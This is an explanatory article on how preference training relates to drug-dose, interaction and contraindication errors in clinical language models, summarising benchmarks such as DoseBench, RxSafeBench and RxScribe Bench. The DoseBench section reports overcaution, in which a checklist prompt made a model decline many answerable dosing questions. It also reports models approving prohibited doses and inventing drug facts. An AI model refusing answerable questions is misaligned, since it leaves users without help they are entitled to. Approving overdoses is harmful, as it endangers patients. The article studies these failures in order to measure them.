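# Preference training and hallucinated drug doses and interactions in clinical language models

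## What is a hallucinated dose or interaction, and how does preference training work?

A clinical language model is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used for medical work such as answering questions about medicines, summarising patients' records, drafting discharge instructions or checking prescriptions for mistakes. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, statements that are false or that the document supplied to the model does not support. A hallucination about medicines may involve a dose, an interaction between two drugs, or a contraindication (a condition or circumstance that rules a drug out). Preference training is one way developers try to reduce these errors. They take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. Developers adopted the technique to make models behave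 in ways people find safe and helpful. Whether it also makes them more accurate about drugs depends partly on the type of error.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) put a Reddit question about the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as part of a test set called DoseBench. The model approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It checked only the daily total, which equals the general maximum of 4,000 mg, and overlooked the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. The model invented nothing, but it still advised taking twice the single-dose limit.

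### Kinds of error

Other mistakes do start from a false fact. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 55 questions about HIV medicines in March 2026. One question concerned ainuovirine, an antiretroviral drug that patients should take on an empty stomach because food raises its concentration in the blood and therefore the risk of side effects. ChatGPT-5.2 answered that meals made no difference. Web access was on, so the error may have come from the model's memory or from a page that it misread. Memory is the more likely source of error when a model answers closed-book, with no document supplied. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested several models on the Chinese pharmacist licensing examination and found that some made up drug names and dosages on the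 more obscure questions.

The natural way to correct a false fact is to supply the true one. For medicines, the usual source is the drug label, the prescribing or package information that a regulator approves. Grounding means basing a model's answer on a supplied or retrieved document, such as a label or a patient's notes.

A checker needs the patient's own file to catch errors about the patient, because a drug label contains no information about individual patients. Fortune (2025) reported that an NHS patient who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis later found an AI-generated summary in his record. It listed type 2 diabetes and a series of medicines, with doses and directions, none of which was accurate. The entry would have been wrong even if every dose had matched its label, because these were not his drugs. The summary appears to have contained unsupported statements, meaning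 statements that the source document neither contains nor implies. In a milder example from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a GPT model added a plan to continue medications as prescribed, which was not in the original note.

The same emergency department study also found a contradicted statement, meaning one that conflicts with the source. Staff had ordered acetaminophen but the patient never received it, and the summary got this wrong. In another case, an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the note, replaced the prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Contradictions should be easier to catch than unsupported statements, because the record contains a specific fact that conflicts with the error.

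Researchers classify these errors differently. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses from African primary care and found 50 with hallucinated content. One response stated that there were no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note did not mention hydration. The paper classed this as a contradiction, but under the definitions above it is an unsupported statement. Twenty of the 50 cases could not be classified because the evaluators had not explained their judgments well enough. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, give the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin although the notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They class this as a conflict with the input, but it could equally be classed as a failure to apply a rule that the model has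 probably learned.

Failures to apply knowledge may be the larger problem in practice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside. An expert clinician marked its medication reviews for 277 patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it identified all the issues and the right interventions in only 46.9% of patients. Across 178 failures, errors of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors six to one. For instance, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or was confident where the record was unclear. The small share of factual errors is more striking because the model had no access to the British National Formulary or any other reference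 work. But the study tested only one model, on coded records without free-text notes, and only one clinician marked the results, so I don't expect the exact ratio to hold elsewhere.

Models can also omit necessary warnings. When Huang and colleagues asked about a missed dose of Biktarvy, an HIV combination pill, ChatGPT-5.2 said only that the patient should take it as soon as possible. It left out the 18-hour limit, after which the patient should skip the dose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports a worse omission. In the original discharge instructions, a physician had stopped two drugs, lowered the dose of a third and given directions for the blood thinner warfarin, but one model's version contained no medication instructions.

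An omission is not strictly a hallucination, but it matters here because a model can reduce its false statements simply by saying less. Many checking methods also miss omissions, because they split an answer into claims (single checkable facts) and test each one, and a missing warning yields no claim to test. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoned patients and counted 1.45 omissions per record for GPT-5.1 against 0.68 for physicians. Fabrications were 0.24 and 0.28 per record, with no significant difference, so counting only fabrications would have suggested that the model did as well as the physicians. The review *Large language models in healthcare* observes that leaving out a contraindication may do as much harm as inventing something.

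For some questions the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the available information does not settle the matter. One of the Reddit questions in DoseBench asks whether a person can take another 500 mg of paracetamol if the first 500 mg did not work well enough. Nobody can answer that without knowing when the person took the first dose. Another asks about taking 1,500 mg at once, and under the dosing rules the answer is no. Abstaining on that second question would be over-refusal.

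### From predicting text to preferring answers

Developers train a model in stages, and preference training comes late. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The less probability it gave to the words that came next, the larger the penalty, which doesn't directly depend on whether those words are true. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give the example of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. A model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a heavy penalty whenever the training text contains any other response. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and places, including wrong ones, will probably score better.

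Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers write or collect prompts with good answers and train the model to mimic those answers, as *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes. If an example gives 400 mg of ibuprofen, training makes that answer more probable and all the alternatives together less probable. But because the examples contain only good answers, nothing in them marks 800 mg in particular as a mistake.

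Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Most medical experiments with preference pairs use this method, known as DPO, or something close to it.

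### The DPO loss

The derivation begins with the goal of the older method, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drift. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The best possible model for that goal has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

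Here $\pi^*$ is that best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is very expensive to compute. Fortunately $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume, following a standard account of choice called the Bradley–Terry model, that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

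$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them.
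- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

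The quantity $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the older method's penalty for drift still applies implicitly, through the reference model.

For example, suppose an adult has taken one 200 mg tablet of over-the-counter ibuprofen, it has not helped, and the prompt asks how much to take for the next dose. The US label for Advil, a common brand, allows two tablets if one does not work, with four to six hours between doses and no more than six tablets (1,200 mg) in 24 hours. The chosen answer is therefore 400 mg with those limits, and the rejected answer is 800 mg. The log-probabilities below are made up for illustration.

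| | Chosen answer (400 mg) | Rejected answer (800 mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability after some training | −18 | −25 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both changes are zero. The expression inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is also zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. After some training, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the loss is about 0.47. The correct answer is now roughly seven times as likely as it was at the start, and the incorrect one is about a twentieth as likely.

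With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08. A larger $\beta$ thus lets the model reach a low loss with a smaller departure from the reference. The size of each training step also depends on the margin. The pair in the example has a weight of 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 once the margin reaches 0.5, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weighting, which only pushed chosen answers up and rejected answers down, the model's summaries degenerated into one repeated word. DPO can also fail, and the formula shows one way this can happen. Changes of −1 for the correct dose and −6 for the wrong one would produce the same margin of 0.5, although the correct dose would have become less likely.

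### Where the truth comes from

This calculation uses no drug reference. If a careless labeller had marked 800 mg as the chosen answer, the same arithmetic would have made the model more likely to give that overdose. What a model learns about medicines from DPO therefore depends on whether the person or system that labelled the pairs was right.

The source of preference labels can vary widely within a single study. Savage and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2, on several clinical tasks. For sorting patient messages by urgency, a physician decided which answer was correct. For diagnosis and treatment questions, the chosen answer came from a medical exam's answer key, and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. For summaries of discharge notes, the chosen text was GPT-4's version and the rejected text was the older Llama 2's. Because the summary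 labels depended only on which model wrote the text, a pair would favour GPT-4's version even if it misstated a dose that Llama 2 had copied correctly.

Tian and colleagues tried to make preference labels reflect factual accuracy. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and used GPT-3.5 to split every answer into claims. In one version, a second model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and the answer with the larger share of supported claims became the chosen one. The other version used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and used the share that gave the most common answer as a measure of the model's confidence. This version is cheaper to run, but a model that gave the same wrong drug dose all 20 times would get a perfect score for it.

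Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores answers directly instead of using pairs. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a scoring rule gives each a number, and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, and a program awards one point to any answer that agrees with the label. If one answer earns the point, the average is 0.25, so that answer becomes more likely and the other three less so. If all four are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO is attractive for drug facts because a program can mark answers the model has just written, whereas basic DPO works from a fixed set of pairs. But the scoring rule can miss as much as a human labeller. A program that only compared a day's total paracetamol with 4,000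 mg would have given full marks to GPT-4o-mini's advice to take 2,000 mg at once.

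## How are drug-fact errors measured, and how often do models make them?

Published error rates for drug facts vary widely, partly because researchers score answers differently. For example, GPT-4o-mini advised taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. Its answer contained three checkable claims: the typical daily maximum is 4,000 mg, two doses of 2,000 mg are safe, and people with liver problems should consult a professional. Only the second is wrong, so the answer would score 67% if a researcher measured the share of correct claims, but zero if the researcher recorded only whether the model approved a prohibited dose.

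### What the common measures count

The share of correct claims is a popular measure because it works on free text of any length. Usually every claim counts equally, so a wrong dose of warfarin lowers the score as much as a wrong tablet colour. Padding an answer with true claims also raises the score. If GPT-4o-mini had added three more true remarks about paracetamol, its score would have risen from 67% to 83%, even with the overdose still in its answer.

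When there is a source document, researchers often count unsupported and contradicted statements instead. Which model looks better can depend on what the count is divided by. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) had four models transcribe handwritten prescriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro fabricated fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 over the same number of runs, 530 against 600. But when the team pooled every field the models had filled in, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher false-positive rate, 14.75% against 8.91%.

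An unsupported statement can also be true. Prescriptions in that study usually gave only a brand name, so any active ingredient a model supplied had no support on the page. Somil and colleagues therefore counted an ingredient as fabricated only if it was wrong.

The false approval rate is the share of prohibited doses that a model says are allowed. It measures an error that could lead to an overdose, but a model that rejected every dose would score zero, the best possible result. Recognition of missing information is the share of undecidable questions that a model calls undecidable. Likewise, a model that always abstains scores 100%. Neither number means much unless the researchers also report how often the model approves permitted doses.

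Severity grading also measures how much harm an error is likely to cause. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* was an early test of four models on critically ill patients. The models often matched drugs with the right doses and routes, but they still made many recommendations that the reviewers graded as life-threatening, because they did not consistently take account of the individual patient. GPT-4 made the fewest such recommendations. A check of drug facts alone would have passed much of that output. However, severity grades depend on expert judgement, and experts can disagree about complex patients. Fixed rules avoid this disagreement but are crude. For example, Somil and colleagues put every wrong active ingredient in their most serious tier, whether the drug was an antihistamine or a blood thinner.

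### Can a language model do the marking?

Expert marking is slow, so many studies use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers also use judge models to label preference pairs, as Tian and colleagues did, so errors that a judge model doesn't detect can end up in the training data.

Wrong doses are probably among the harder errors for a judge to catch. *MedHallu* (2025) tested models on 10,000 medical question-and-answer pairs with hallucinated answers, and the models struggled most with hallucinations that were closest to the truth. A wrong dose can be that close, since changing 400 mg to 800 mg alters only one number. Supplying the relevant knowledge helped, and with it general-purpose models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones. Letting models answer "not sure" also improved precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated.

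*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports high agreement between its automated checks and board-certified clinicians. But a judge model can agree with clinicians on most answers and still miss rare errors. If 5% of answers contain a wrong dose, a judge that passes every answer will agree with a perfect clinician 95% of the time. A study that relies on a judge model should report the share of clinician-confirmed dose errors that the judge also flags, which is more useful than overall agreement.

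### DoseBench: 230 questions about two painkillers

Kousar and colleagues had models answer yes, no or ambiguous, so they didn't need a judge. Their test, DoseBench, has 230 questions about adults taking over-the-counter paracetamol or ibuprofen. They took 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing medical datasets and wrote eight. Two annotators independently labelled every question using official US drug facts, and agreed on 222.

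The annotators checked the size of the dose, the time since the last one and the total over the previous 24 hours. In 74 questions the dose passed every check, so they marked it as permitted. In 114 it broke at least one rule under any reasonable reading, so they marked it as prohibited. The other 42 questions were ambiguous. Each of eight models answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted.

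| Model | Accuracy (%) | False approval rate (%) | Permitted doses recognised (%) | Ambiguous questions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 28.9 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8 | 24.6 | 60.8 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 89.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 | 36.0 | 58.1 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 87.8 | 9.5 |
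| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8 | 14.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 |

Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, which is poor, since answering "no" every time would score 49.6%. False approvals varied much more, from 14.0% to 60.5%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. However, Qwen2.5-14B correctly approved only about a fifth of the allowed doses. Larger models did not reliably produce fewer false approvals, and within the Qwen family the middle-sized model had the fewest.

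GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra date from 2026, and the other six models from 2024. Kousar and colleagues ran the two newer models with reasoning effort set to "none" and asked every model for an explanation of one or two sentences. The scores therefore don't show how well the newer models would do if they first worked through the arithmetic these questions require.

The annotators used the ambiguous label not only for questions with missing information, but also for questions that needed clinical judgement beyond the test's rules and for most questions that were mainly about side effects. A model could give a sensible answer to a question of either of these last two kinds and still lose the point.

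### A second look at the 2,000 mg answer

The Reddit user who asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day gave the daily total, 4,000 mg, in brackets. Under DoseBench's rules, the single dose alone is enough to decide the answer. The total also exceeds the 24-hour limit of 3,000 mg on the US label for Tylenol Extra Strength, although the user did not name a product.

GPT-4o-mini answered yes, with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. When asked whether someone could take 1,500 mg at once, it answered no, again with a confidence of 9 out of 10, because a single dose is typically limited to 1,000 mg. The model could therefore produce the relevant limit but did not apply it to the first question. The user's mention of the daily total may have led it to check only that total.

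Across the whole test, the models' stated confidence was a weak indicator of whether their answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's confidence averaged 0.88 when it was right and 0.86 when it was wrong. GPT-5.6-terra's averaged 0.92 when it was right and 0.86 when it was wrong.

Repeating the question did not expose the errors either. On average, 93.6% of GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a question matched its most common answer, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of questions. In all eight models, consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points. This is a problem for the one of Tian and colleagues' two labelling methods that rewards this kind of consistency.

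### What happened when the models got help

Kousar and colleagues asked the models the same questions using four prompts. The standard prompt contained only the question and the instructions for answering. The second added a checklist of points to consider (tablet strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and missing information). The third instead added a drug fact sheet with the dosing rules and warnings, and the fourth included both. The table gives the median change from the standard prompt, in percentage points.

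| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | −0.2 (fell in 4 of 8 models) | −9.2 (fell in all 8) | +25.0 (rose in all 8) |
| Drug facts | +3.7 (rose in all 8) | 0.0 (rose in 3, fell in 3) | −13.1 (fell in 6) |
| Both | +3.0 (rose in 7) | −6.1 (fell in 7) | −2.4 (fell in 5) |

The checklist contained no information about either drug, so it mostly made models more hesitant. The effect was extreme in GPT-5.4-mini. Its false approvals fell from 22.8% to zero and it recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions, but its accuracy dropped to 30.9% because it correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer. Reporting only the false approval rate would have made this look like a complete success.

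Giving the models drug facts made all of them more accurate. GPT-5.6-terra gained most, going from 54.8% to 67.0%, but its false approvals stayed at 14.9% and it recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from recognising 14 of them to one. Perhaps models given the dose limits tend to calculate an answer even when the time of the last dose is missing, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from telling the models which rules the annotators had used, since general advice on paracetamol allows more per day than some US product labels do.

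With both additions, GPT-5.6-terra reached 62.2% accuracy and recognised 76.2% of ambiguous questions, but it still approved 12.3% of prohibited doses. That seems a better balance than either addition achieved alone.

Kousar and colleagues wrote an ordinary program, rather than a language model, that extracted drugs, doses and times from the text and applied the explicit limits on the label. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Most of the failures came from extracting times, because people describe when they took a tablet in too many ways for simple pattern matching.

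### Interactions and contraindications

DoseBench excludes prescription drug interactions. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers them with 2,443 simulated consultations, of which 1,380 involve an interaction and 1,063 a contraindication. The team collected drug information from medical websites, and a language model then wrote conversations between doctors and patients that contained one of the risks listed there, either stated or implied. At the end of each conversation, the model under test had to choose between three drugs: one unrelated to the complaint, one that would treat it but was unsafe for this patient, and one meant to be both effective and safe.

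The eight models averaged 44.2% on contraindications and 28.2% on interactions, and every model scored lower on interactions. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, scored highest on both, with 59.3% and 38.1%. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%.

Random guessing would score about 33%, so seven of the eight models did worse than chance on interactions. A lack of drug knowledge alone would not explain that. The models most likely chose the unsafe drug because it fits the symptoms and is wrong only because of something else the patient takes.

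The answer key may also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues treated a drug as safe if it could treat the condition and its database entry did not list the risk in the conversation. Such a drug could still be unsuitable for the patient for another reason, or the entry could be incomplete. GPT-4, which was also one of the models tested, scored the cases for realism and correctness to decide which ones to keep. Both halves of the test used the same procedure, so the gap between the two kinds of risk is more credible than the absolute scores, although the answer key could be less reliable for interactions.

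The way a question is posed can change the score considerably. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* tested GPT-4o-mini on lists of three drugs that contained one interaction, and the model identified it in 86.6% of cases. It identified 93.8% of interactions in the most serious category and 73.3% in the mildest tested. When asked whether two drugs interacted at all, it found only 46.7% of the real interactions. The lists made the task easier because there was always an interaction to find. A doctor checking a prescription doesn't know whether there is one, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

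Measured error rates also depend on which drugs are tested. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, models performed strongly on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training, so an average over common drugs would miss both weaknesses.

Test designers can also make a test harder through the questions they choose. For RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted questions from US and British drug references and pharmacists refined them. The developers then kept only questions that Gemini could not answer correctly without the reference text (*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, 2025). Closed-book scores on RxQA therefore probably understate what a model knows about medicines in general.

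In the journal version of that study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, primary care physicians answered 67.4% of the easier RxQA questions correctly with the relevant labels in front of them. Google's medical system AMIE, which could search the same references, got 73.8%.

### Newer models reading prescriptions

RxScribe Bench tests more recent models on a different task, transcribing handwritten prescriptions. Somil and colleagues collected 200 prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India and gave each image to four leading models three times, for 600 runs per model. Each model had to fill in a form with the medicines, clinical details and administrative information. Two people had independently transcribed every prescription, with 96% agreement, and a program compared the model's entries with theirs.

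| Model | Fabricated medication entries in 600 runs | Blank fields filled in (%) | Hard-to-read fields left empty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 17.1 | 19.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 20.7 | 19.9 |

The models averaged between 0.7 and 1 fabricated medication entry per prescription. Most of these entries gave the wrong active ingredient for a real drug on the page, and fewer were entirely invented drugs. The form required models to supply an active ingredient, which the prescription rarely stated, so the ingredient errors measure knowledge of Indian brand names more than faithfulness to the prescription.

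The figures for blank fields come closer to measuring unsupported statements in the ordinary sense. Claude Opus 5 filled in about a fifth of the fields that the prescription left empty, nearly three times GPT-5.6's share. There was a trade-off, because the two models that most often invented values for blank fields were also the most willing to attempt difficult handwriting. A transcriber had read all of those difficult fields, so leaving one empty was an omission.

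RxScribe Bench is a limited guide to dose errors because its form records how often and for how long to take each medicine but has no separate column for strength, and because some mistakes came from misreading the image. It does show that leading models still fabricated drug information in 2026.

Other recent tests cover more of prescribing. *RxEval* (2026) has models choose medications at successive points in a patient's hospital record and includes 969 different drugs. Rx-LLM, a test suite that Kousar and colleagues mention, includes dose changes for patients with poor kidney function. Human ratings of newer models are scarcer. A version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) that includes GPT-5.6 Luna had two qualified reviewers rate prescribing advice for 12 patient profiles. When the model was given retrieved documents, its average ratings ranged from 4.54 to 4.83 out of 5.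 These ratings are good, but 12 patients are too few to reveal any but very common errors.

### How much can a sample establish?

Suppose a model gives a wrong dose at a true rate $p$, and a researcher checks $n$ independent cases. The chance of finding no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

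If a model makes no errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. With no errors in 3,000 cases, the rate could be as high as about 0.1%, which would still mean 1,000 wrong doses in a million answers. With no errors in 12 patients, it could be as high as 22%. GPT-5.4-mini approved none of 114 prohibited doses, but its true rate of false approvals could be as high as 2.6%.

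The formula assumes that the grader detects every error. If a judge model detects only half of the wrong doses, the true error rate could be about 2% even if it finds no errors in 300 cases. Repeated answers to the same question don't count as new cases, so the 2,400 runs in RxScribe Bench cover only 200 prescriptions.

The test cases also have to resemble those the model will handle in use. Stanford HAI's *holistic evaluation of large language models for medical applications* cites a JAMA review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. Answering a thousand exam questions without an error would be weak evidence of how often a model makes errors on a ward where patients have failing kidneys and incomplete notes.

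Testing preference training means comparing two models, which takes even larger samples. Suppose training cut false approvals from 15% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 680 prohibited doses per model if the two models answered separate sets of questions. They could use fewer if both models answered the same questions, but DoseBench has only 114 prohibited doses.

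## Why do models invent drug facts, and what does medical fine-tuning change?

Whether preference training can correct a wrong drug fact depends partly on why the model got it wrong. If the model has learned the right answer but often gives another one, training only has to make the right answer more likely. If it never learned the fact, training may teach it to guess. Models seem more likely to be missing facts about contraindications than other drug facts, perhaps because the text they learn from mentions a drug's uses far more often than the reasons to avoid it.

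### What the training text leaves out

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured this gap for 574 drugs. For each drug, they took three uses and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a large database of biomedical facts. They looked for the disease named in each one in the drug's English Wikipedia article and in about 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. They also searched the US drug labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs.

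| Text searched | Uses mentioned (%) | Contraindications mentioned (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 9.8 | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3 | 11.4 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0 | 15.9 | 2.19 |
| Whole drug label | 23.7 | 22.9 | 1.05 |

The odds of a mention are the chance that the text includes a fact divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio compares these odds for uses and contraindications of the same drug, so famous drugs with long articles can't distort it. A ratio of 1 means the text covers both equally. Wikipedia and PubMed clearly cover uses more than contraindications, while the labels show almost no difference. When half of the PubMed search targeted adverse effects and contraindications, coverage of contraindications was only 1.2 percentage points higher than with a general search.

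PrimeKG uses the word "contraindication" loosely. Human annotators read a sample of the matching sentences and classed over 80% of those about contraindications as warnings or precautions, and only about a tenth as outright prohibitions. This helps explain why the label's "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications. Most of the others that the label mentioned were in its warnings or its advice for particular groups of patients, so a system that retrieves only the "Contraindications" section will miss them. More than three-quarters of the facts were missing even from whole labels, partly because PrimeKG often lists a narrow subtype of a disease where the text gives only the general name.

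Rayeed and colleagues then checked whether models show the same imbalance. They gave five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, closed-book questions about 600 uses and 600 contraindications. Each question offered five diseases, so random guessing would score 20%. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 14 billion. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% in the smallest model to 49.8% in the largest, but accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%. We can't tell from this test whether the much larger models available in late 2026 have the same gap.

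Missing text probably doesn't fully explain the errors. When Wikipedia mentioned the fact, the 14-billion-parameter model got 84.2% of uses right but only 40.0% of contraindications, though this group included just 40 contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles give a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. They didn't have the models' training text, so they could show only a correlation between coverage and accuracy.

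A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of inventing one. In a harder version of the test, the wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and the model could also choose "not enough information". Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 50.7% of the contraindication questions and IBM's Granite-3.1-8B on 67.5%. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, rarely abstained and got 64.0% wrong. The three models are similar in size, so the difference may well come from how their developers trained them.

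The same three models then answered with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed to consult. When the passage mentioned the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses, so the models could use written safety information at least as well as information about benefits. When the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its wider family, abstentions rose by 32.9 points on contraindications and 26.0 points on uses. Rayeed and colleagues consider abstaining the right behaviour here, since the passage didn't contain the answer. But accuracy also fell, by 8.9 and 11.3 points respectively, because the models abstained on some questions they had previously answered correctly. When the passage mentioned only the wider family, the models abstained less and often picked a related but wrong disease.

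For contraindications, an extract from the drug label worked better than the Wikipedia and PubMed passage, but only if the label mentioned the condition. On the 135 questions where it did, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%, so the models still failed to choose the right condition 44% of the time. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points, from 17.1%. The net gain across all 346 questions was only about three points.

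### Guessing from a drug's name

When a model knows little about a drug, the name can still provide a clue, because drug names contain standard parts that indicate the type of medicine, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached about 650 of these parts to made-up beginnings to create fictitious drugs such as "dimicillin". They asked ten models whether each one was an effective and appropriate treatment for a particular condition. For comparison, they also asked about wholly invented words such as "dimiglimto".

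The models accepted the fictitious drugs as real more often than they accepted the wholly invented words. In a multiple-choice version that offered "non-existent drug" as an option, larger models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Google's Gemini models were more likely than the 7-billion-parameter models to pick the type of medicine the name suggested. Knowing more about drug names may therefore make this mistake more likely.

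To find out where invented details came from, annotators checked 70 answers that had treated a fictitious drug as real. In 55 of them, at least some of the claims were true of a real drug. Often the model had treated the invented name as another name for an existing medicine and copied over its properties. The annotators couldn't trace any of the claims in the other 15. Mo and colleagues chose only answers that had made this mistake, so these figures don't measure how often models make it.

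The same confusion affects real medicines. OLMo-3-7B attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine with a similar name. In the multiple-choice task, this model also relied more on the standard part of the name when a drug appeared less often in its training text. The correlation was weak (−0.21), but it is consistent with models relying on the name when their training text contains little about the drug.

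Readers would find it hard to spot this kind of guessing, because most answers that accepted a fictitious drug expressed no uncertainty. Mo and colleagues also asked three models to explain their answers about 70 real drugs that the models seemed to identify mainly from part of the name. No model mentioned that part of the name in more than three of its explanations. Prompting models to reason before they answered made them less likely to accept fictitious drugs, but slightly more likely to reject real ones.

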